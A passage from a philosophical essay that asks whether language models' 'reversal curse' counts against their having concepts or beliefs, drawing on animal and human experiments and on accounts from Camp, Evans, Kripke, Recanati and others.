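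Over the first 40 trials, the baboons were right 54.1% of the time when the pairs stayed together and 45.6% of the time when the partners changed. Compared with the original training, they needed about a third fewer blocks of trials to learn the reversed pairs, but about three quarters more to learn the swapped ones. Training in one direction had evidently taught them something about the reverse direction, but not enough to use reliably.

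Chartier and Fagot put more weight on the pair that each baboon had learned better, where the scores were 66% and 32.5%. Part of this difference may come from a preference for one shape. The overall scores average equal numbers of trials with each sample, so the baboons must also have chosen that shape about 58% of the time when shown the other pair's sample. Chartier and Fagot reject this explanation because the scores for the other sample did not differ significantly from chance. The overall scores are still safer evidence because a preference for one shape would raise the score with one sample and lower it with the other.

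Matching to sample is a multiple-choice test, so an animal could succeed without a reverse link. It could look at each option, recall which item used to follow it, and choose the option whose partner was on the screen. Language models seem to do something like this when they pick the right name for a description from a list. Most monkeys apparently fail to reverse the pairs even though the test allows this strategy.

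### Surprise in human and macaque brains

An animal might learn the reverse direction but fail to show it in its choices. Van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, therefore used a brain scanner to measure surprise. They tested 55 adults and four macaques with pictures of objects and arbitrary labels, which in the first experiment were invented spoken words. Some pairs always began with the picture and others with the word, so neither order was strange in itself.

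The people watched short training videos on three consecutive days. In the scanner, 70% of the trials repeated the pairs as they had learned them. The rest were split equally among wrong pairs in the familiar order, right pairs in the new order and wrong pairs in the new order. If someone had learned the pairs in both directions, their brain should respond more strongly to wrong pairs than to right ones in either order.

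The people's brains responded more strongly to wrong pairs, across a wide network that included language areas but extended well beyond them. The researchers detected no difference between the two directions. The two macaques in this experiment showed no sign of having learned the pairs after the first three days. After about 960 more trials per pair, their brains also responded more strongly to wrong pairs, but only when the pairs appeared in the order the monkeys had learned.

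Spoken words may be poor labels for a monkey, so the second experiment used abstract shapes. The researchers also linked some pictures to larger rewards to make the pictures matter to the macaques. The three macaques learned the pairs from the initial short training, but again in only one direction. People also reversed these pairs, though the effect was weaker than with spoken words.

The people in the second experiment also rated how often they had seen each pair. They rated correct pairs in the reversed order nearly as high as pairs in the learned order, which had appeared seven times as often in the scanner. They rated incorrect pairs much lower, even though these had appeared as rarely as the correct reversed pairs. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues interpret this as a memory illusion in which people think they have seen the reversed pairs before.

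The researchers' statement that the human brain "fully and spontaneously" reverses the pairs is a little too strong. The study had many more trials in the learned order, which made it less sensitive to surprise in the reversed order, and failing to detect a difference does not show that the directions are equal. The response could also come from forward recall. If the wrong picture follows a word, the brain might recall the word that belongs with the picture and register the mismatch. But the macaques could have done this too, so the difference between the species would still need explaining.

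Four adult macaques are also a small sample for a claim about a species, and they lack adult humans' lifetime of practice with words and numbers. But van Kerkoerle and colleagues point to an earlier study in which infants of four to five months learned that invented words with one syllable pattern went with a picture of a fish, and words with another pattern went with a picture of a lion. The infants' brain responses indicated surprise at wrong pairs whether the word or the picture came first, so years of schooling are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the difference between humans and macaques.

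### Do people practise the reverse direction?

Models in the reversal experiments get no practice in the missing direction unless researchers supply it, but people may get some from even a single sentence, without anyone noticing. For example, a person who reads that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" can look back at his name after reaching the title, or imagine a concert where an announcer gives the title first.

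Experiments can also provide such practice by accident. Chartier and Fagot have warned that research on symmetry in people generally lacks rigour. Navarro and Wasserman report problems in nearly all of the 37 human studies they reviewed. Many showed both items of a pair on screen together, so participants could look at them in either order. Many also gave instructions that suggested the pairs worked both ways.

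Navarro and Wasserman designed a task in which reversing the pairs would cause mistakes. For example, a participant might learn to choose a colour pattern when shown a picture of an object. But when shown that pattern, the participant had to choose a different picture. On some trials, the original picture appeared as the wrong option, which would tempt anyone who had reversed the first pair.

Twenty people who had only one-way pairs to learn were right on 54% of the tempting trials and 71% of comparable trials without the temptation. In a second experiment, the sample disappeared a second before the options appeared, and another 20 people scored 58% and 75%. Of the 40 people, 37 did worse on the tempting trials. Pigeons had shown no such effect in an earlier version of the task.

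This is good evidence that people reverse pairs without help from the experimenters, even when doing so loses them points. But Navarro and Wasserman could not stop people from rehearsing silently. The tempting picture was also on the screen, so a participant could have recalled its partner in the forward direction and chosen the picture for that reason. A better test for a reverse link is to have people produce the missing item with no options in view, as in the older experiments with word pairs.

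Silent repetition of words can't explain the result with infants, who have no words to repeat. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, can replay a sequence of events forwards and backwards in people and other animals. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues speculate that in humans this replay has spread to the areas that handle symbols, which could explain the infants' result.

If they are right, a person who learns a fact in one order may later unintentionally practise it in the reverse order. We should then compare people at least as much with the model that Golovneva and colleagues trained on reversed copies of each sentence as with a model trained in the ordinary way. The human advantage could come largely from this kind of extra training, though nobody has shown that it does.

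No published experiment seems to give people and language models the same reversal task. Researchers could teach both groups the facts about the invented celebrities in one order, then ask for the missing names. Giving the people a demanding task between sentences would limit rehearsal. If either group scored near zero, the researchers could follow Ebbinghaus's method and teach it the facts again in the other order. It would have kept a trace of them that the first test missed if it learned the true pairs faster than mismatched ones.

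### How far the parity argument goes

The parity argument refutes the claim that anything unable to reverse what it has learned must lack concepts, because the person who has to start from the top of the verse still has concepts. A more careful critic will say that the comparison with people leaves out a difference in degree, because people who learn pairs or facts in one order usually have some success in the other, while the fine-tuned models had none.

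The difference is real, but it may not bear on concepts. The quiz contestant who couldn't recall Utzon's name understood at once when someone whispered it. Suppose she could recall every fact only in the order in which she first heard it. She would score zero on reverse questions, but we would attribute that to a strange memory rather than a lack of concepts.

A critic can also argue that people and models differ in kind. People seem inclined to treat a pair as going together in both directions, so strongly that they misremember having seen the reverse order and sometimes reverse things they shouldn't. An ordinary autoregressive model has no such inclination when it learns from its training text. Chartier and Fagot propose that people and baboons store both which item came first and the fact that the two belong together. The fine-tuned models seem to have stored only the order. This counts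 against the claim that people and models share one limit, except perhaps for lists.

A tendency to pair things in both directions is not the same as a concept of either thing. Macaques showed no reversal in the scanner, but they can match the faces and voices of monkeys they know. They may well have a lasting representation of a particular companion even though they don't reverse arbitrary pairs. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues suggest testing macaques with faces and voices, by letting them learn a new monkey's face and then its voice, then playing the voice first and measuring their surprise when the wrong face follows.

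The parity argument gives no positive reason to credit a model with concepts. We credit the person reciting the poem with concepts because she can explain what a line means, disagree with it or notice that it applies to her neighbour. A critic can accept that her trouble recalling the previous line doesn't count against her having concepts, and still ask whether a model does anything comparable with the name "Daphne Barrington".

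## Do other accounts of concepts and belief count the failure against models?

The generality constraint concerns which thoughts someone can have, not how easily they recall them. Philosophers have proposed other conditions on concepts and beliefs that do concern recall, or what a thinker does with stored information. A model could satisfy the constraint and still fail one of these. We can compare these conditions by considering a model with the reversal curse that has learned, only from sentences that put the name first, that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time".

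### Thinking of something without the usual trigger

A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its field of view. Some state in its brain triggers the snap, but the frog presumably can't use that state to think about flies when none are around. In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Camp (2009) treats freedom from such triggers, or stimulus-independence, as part of having concepts. A thinker must be able to recombine its representations and entertain many of the resulting thoughts without directly confronting what they are about. An animal that works out how to reach food it can't see shows some stimulus-independence, because it has to represent both the absent food and the steps towards it.

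The model's access to the fact about Barrington looks like the frog's snap, in that her name brings up the description and nothing else seems to. One could add that an ordinary language model produces text only in response to a prompt, so all its representations depend on a trigger.

However, Camp's condition concerns direct confrontation with the thing itself, not its name. If a friend mentions Tom Cruise and you think of his mother, the name prompted your thought, but neither person is present. A model trained only on text has no direct contact with people, so it meets this part of the condition too easily. To apply the condition usefully, we need a counterpart to the frog's fly, and the best candidate is the particular sequence of words that came before the description in training. If the model's representation of Barrington became active only after those words, the model would be in much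 the same position as the frog.

The fine-tuned models do slightly better than this, since they answer forward questions in new wordings, though always with the name in the question. A model that produced her name by itself would be better evidence of stimulus-independence. Models that reason before answering do this when they search through names for the right one. They supply their own cue to reach an answer, which is more like the animal's planning than the frog's snap.

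Camp requires many thoughts, but not all of them, so one failed cue doesn't show that the model has no concept of Barrington. If the model also failed to retrieve her from her colleagues, her home town and her other productions, and could do so only from her name, it would have a serious problem by Camp's standard, even if it met the generality constraint whenever it was given her name. The experiments can't distinguish these two cases, because each invented celebrity has only one description.

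### Putting one belief to many uses

Most English speakers follow rules of grammar that they couldn't state. Their brains presumably store information about these rules, but it would be odd to say that the speakers believe them. Stephen Stich gave two reasons for this in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978): the speakers are not conscious of the rules, and the stored information is isolated from the inferences they draw. Suppose a woman believes that if a certain rule is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. If she also believes that the rule is correct, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If the information is only in the part of her brain that processes language, she won't draw that conclusion.

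Evans drew a similar distinction in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). A rat may learn to avoid a food that has made it ill. A man who believes that the food is poisonous may also avoid it, but he could instead give it to an enemy, use it to kill himself, or take small doses to build up his resistance. Evans held that a belief can serve many projects, and that its effect on each depends on what else the person believes and wants. The rat's state leads only to avoidance. We may describe that state using the word "poisonous" without supposing that the rat has the concept.

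A critic can compare the model to the rat. The model can use its information about Barrington to answer questions that contain her name, but not questions that contain only the description. Models also have trouble combining facts from separate sentences unless they write out the intermediate step. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related condition from Fodor, that a system's representations should affect its behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. They argue that evidence is growing that language models meet this condition, but they list the reversal curse among the open questions.

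It is hard to say how much integration we should demand. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) base a very strict standard on the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's view that no belief stands alone. By this standard, a model believes something only if it also believes everything that follows logically from it and nothing that contradicts it. The reversed sentence about Barrington follows from the original, so a model that didn't believe the reversed sentence wouldn't believe the original either.

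No human could meet this standard, since we would have to believe every theorem that follows from the axioms of arithmetic we accept. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a version of Llama 3 that answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. By this standard, the model doesn't believe that platypuses are mammals, though plenty of people would give the same three answers. Fierro and colleagues also derive a more lenient standard from J. L. Austin, which covers only relevant consequences and allows for exceptions, and Llama 3 meets it. The reversal curse is still a problem under the lenient standard, because few consequences of a fact are more relevant than the same fact in reverse.

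People also have information that they can use to answer one question but not another. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), use the example of someone who can't think of an English word that ends in "mt" but can spell "dreamt" without hesitation. They propose describing what people know with a table of which information is available for which task. The table for our model would list the fact about Barrington as available when someone asks what she directs but not when someone asks who the director is.

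The person who can't think of "dreamt" still has a belief about how to spell it, and the model might likewise have a belief about Barrington. The rat can use what it has learned only to avoid the food, but the model can do more with its fact once it has written it down, because the fact is then in its context. A version of Stich's example could test whether the model can also use the fact while it is only in its weights. The prompt would say that if Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", then the festival programme contains a mistake, and ask whether the programme is right. A model that could answer without first writing the fact down would have used it in a new inference, despite the reversal curse.

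Of these conditions, inferential integration gives the critic the strongest case, because a fact that the model can retrieve in only one direction is clearly less well integrated than it should be. But this condition distinguishes beliefs from other stored information. Although Evans thought that beliefs require concepts, someone can have the concepts for a particular belief without having the belief. I can have concepts of Barrington and of directing and have no belief about what she directs. To reach a conclusion about concepts, the critic would have to show that nearly everything the model has stored about Barrington is isolated in this way, even when her name is in the question.

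### Knowing which person

Evans also held that nobody can think about a particular thing without knowing which thing it is. He called this Russell's principle, after Bertrand Russell. He took this knowledge to require an ability to tell the thing apart from all others, by perceiving it now, being able to recognise it, or knowing something true of it alone. In *The Varieties of Reference*, he imagined a man who once saw two identical steel balls hanging from the same point and circling it. The man believes nothing about one ball that he doesn't also believe about the other. According to the principle, he can't think about just one of them.

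A model that has only processed text must rely on distinguishing facts. Our model has one for Barrington, because her name leads it to a description that fits nobody else. Mary Lee Pfeiffer is a harder case because GPT-4 often couldn't name her son when given her name, and being Cruise's mother may be the only thing about her that most texts mention. If her name led the model to nothing else that was true only of her, then by Russell's principle it couldn't think about her. The principle would then count the failure against the model's concept of Pfeiffer, but not against its concept of Cruise.

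Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, which began as lectures in 1970, contains the best-known reply. Many people can say only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which doesn't distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann, but they still refer to Feynman when they use his name. Kripke explained this by a chain of speakers, each of whom picked up the name from someone else, going back to the people who named Feynman. A speaker at the end of the chain may know almost nothing about him, or have mostly false beliefs about him.

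Millière and Buckner describe how Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models. If a model counts as part of a community of speakers, its words could refer to people it has almost no information about, as ours do. But Kripke required a speaker to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they learned it from, and it is unclear whether models have intentions. Some philosophers reply that a model doesn't need such an intention, because developers build models to reproduce the way people use words. Others think that even mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference.

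Evans could accept much of this. In his account of names, the people who know Pfeiffer personally and call her by her name are "producers" of the practice of using it. Everyone else is a "consumer" who relies on the producers to connect the name to her. Consumers can use the name to refer to Pfeiffer, but Evans denied that this is enough for thinking about her in his demanding sense. So Kripke's reply supports the claim that the model's words refer to Pfeiffer, but Evans can still deny that the model has a concept of her.

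This defence has a drawback. A person who has heard only Pfeiffer's name can wonder whether she is still alive, and this certainly looks like a thought about her. If Evans's standard rules it out, then many ordinary people also fail the standard because they know too little, regardless of the direction in which they learned what they do know. Under Russell's principle, the model would likewise fail because of its ignorance about Pfeiffer, and the reversal curse would matter only as one cause of that ignorance.

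### A note in one file and not in the other

Philosophers often compare what someone knows about a person to a file with that person's name on it. Someone who learns that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother makes two notes, "mother: Pfeiffer" in Cruise's file and "son: Cruise" in Pfeiffer's. In these terms, a model with the reversal curse has only the first note.

In *Mental Files* (2012), François Recanati holds that a mental file refers to a particular person because of how the thinker gets information about that person, such as by seeing her or hearing others use her name. The file can still refer to her if its notes are few or wrong. But he adds a condition, similar to the generality constraint, that a file is a concept only if it can also take in information about the person from other sources. The missing note about Cruise would show that the file on Pfeiffer wasn't a concept only if the file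 couldn't hold such a note at all. Further training on sentences that put her name first would presumably add it.

The comparison with files works less well for Barrington. Someone who had one file for Daphne Barrington and another for the unknown director of "A Journey Through Time" would link the two on learning that they were the same person, and could then use anything in either. A one-way link doesn't fit this picture. This could mean that the model hasn't grasped that Barrington and the director are the same person. But the model may never have had a file for the director, only a note about directing in Barrington's file. We would then expect it to have trouble finding her from the description, because the note is filed under her name.

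The picture also assumes one file per person. Researchers have found something like this in small networks trained on invented families, but not yet for people like Pfeiffer in large models trained on ordinary text.

### Concepts and the links between them

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, separate having a concept from knowing facts that involve it. They distinguish three levels of understanding. Conceptual understanding requires a feature for a thing or property, a pattern in the model's internal activity that connects the thing's many appearances and affects what the model writes. State-of-the-world understanding also requires learning which features go together in fact. Principled understanding requires finding a rule that covers many such facts.

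Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in various languages and to pictures of it. The feature reaches its highest activity only when the text or picture includes the bridge. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum activity, the model claimed to be the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz use a simplified MLP layer to explain how a model stores facts about the bridge. One unit stands for the bridge, and a later unit stands for being in San Francisco. A large weight from the first unit to the second stores the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco, because activity in the first then produces activity in the second. Other weights from the first unit could store that the bridge opened in 1937 and that Joseph Strauss designed it.

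Beckmann and Queloz don't apply this to the reversal curse, but the weights in their example work in only one direction, like the scores in the network with four names. A model could have good features for both Strauss and the bridge but lack a link from Strauss to the bridge. If so, the reversal curse is a gap in the model's factual knowledge, and its concepts are intact.

This is a good description of what may happen with Cruise and Pfeiffer, two people connected by a fact. It is less convincing for Barrington, because there the model fails to get from a description to the person it describes, and conceptual understanding is supposed to include recognising a thing under different descriptions. If "the colored bridge in SF" is evidence of a concept because it activates the bridge feature, then the model's failure to identify Barrington from "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" should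 count against its having a concept of her.

The bridge merely happens to be in San Francisco, just as Barrington merely happens to direct that production, so being contingent doesn't seem enough to make the description a fact about her rather than part of the concept. Beckmann and Queloz set aside the old dispute over whether philosophers can draw a sharp line between what belongs to a concept and what is just a fact about the thing. Without a sharp line, it seems best to look at how many descriptions activate the feature, and a single failure would then count for little.

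The reversal curse may also show that models lack principled understanding. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small transformer that learned to add numbers as on a clock face with 113 hours. It first memorised its examples, but after about 10,000 passes through them it had learned a general method and could answer almost any new sum. A model with a comparable method for reversing the facts in its weights wouldn't need a separate link for each direction. Large models seem to have such a method only for facts in the prompt.

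The failure of one mechanism in a model is weak evidence about the others. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 uses one pathway that starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, and another that starts from Jordan's name and promotes basketball. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models are a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms working in parallel. A model could have a well-developed feature for a person and still use a crude shortcut to answer many questions about them.

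### Belief by degrees

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for judging whether an internal state is a model's way of marking a sentence as true. Researchers look for such states by training probes to tell true sentences from false ones. The marking should usually be accurate on questions we expect the model to answer correctly, and the model should use it to produce its output. The marking should also be coherent and uniform. A model can meet these standards to a greater or lesser extent.

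Coherence requires, among other things, that sentences with the same meaning get the same marking. Herrmann and Levinstein's example is "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", a pair that should cause trouble for a model with the reversal curse. But they would present the model with both complete sentences, whereas in experiments on the curse it has to supply a missing name. "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" contains her name, so the model could check the sentence by recalling the film from her name. It might then mark this sentence and its reverse as true, even though it could not have supplied her name when given only the film.

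To find out, researchers could run a probe on both versions of many such sentences, along with false ones that swap in another celebrity's name. They would have to interpret a failure carefully. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had judged simple statements with over 80% accuracy, and found that their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% on statements with negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The model's beliefs may have been incoherent, or the probes may have picked up something other than belief.

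Uniformity requires the model to mark truth in the same way whether a sentence is about cities, numbers or people. The reversal curse doesn't obviously violate this, since it affects many subjects alike. It would violate uniformity only if the model marked truth differently in sentences in the trained order than in their reversals. This is possible, since Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark that models mark truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities.

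Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence from models because people don't have it either. Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *In-Between Believing* (2001), arguing that we sometimes can't say whether a person believes something. For him, believing something is having a cluster of dispositions, such as being ready to say it, to rely on it and to feel surprised if it turns out to be false. Someone who is slowly forgetting an old acquaintance's surname may recognise it for years after they can no longer recall it. On his account, once we have described what they can and can't do, no further fact settles whether they believe that this is the acquaintance's name.

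Our model also has some of the relevant dispositions and lacks others. When asked about Barrington, it can output what she directs, and it may pick her name from a list, but it can't produce her name unaided. If models can have beliefs at all, this is a natural case of in-between belief. But Schwitzgebel's dispositions include conscious experiences. If models have none, they may fall short of full belief even about facts they can produce in both directions.

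In-between belief doesn't show that the model has a concept of Barrington. The forgetful person is unsure of a surname but can still think about the acquaintance. When we say that the model partly believes something about Barrington, we already assume that it can think about her. A critic who denies that it can will also deny that it has a partial belief.

| Account | Condition | Does the reversal curse count against the model? |
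|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-independence (Camp) | Can think many thoughts about a thing without being confronted with it | Only if most other cues fail too |
| Inferential integration (Stich, Evans) | Can use a belief for many purposes | Yes, as a weakness in its beliefs, but not directly as a lack of concepts |
| Russell's principle (Evans) | Can tell the thing apart from all others | Possibly for Pfeiffer, but not for Cruise |
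| Mental files (Recanati) | Has a file that can take in information from any source | No, if the file is only missing a note |
| Levels of understanding (Beckmann and Queloz) | Has a feature that connects a thing's many appearances | Not for a link between two people, but somewhat when a description fails to activate the feature |
| Coherence and uniformity (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Marks truth consistently across rewordings and subjects | Unknown without a test on complete sentences |
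| In-between belief (Schwitzgebel) | Has enough of the dispositions that make up a belief | It makes the belief partial at most, and leaves concepts undecided |
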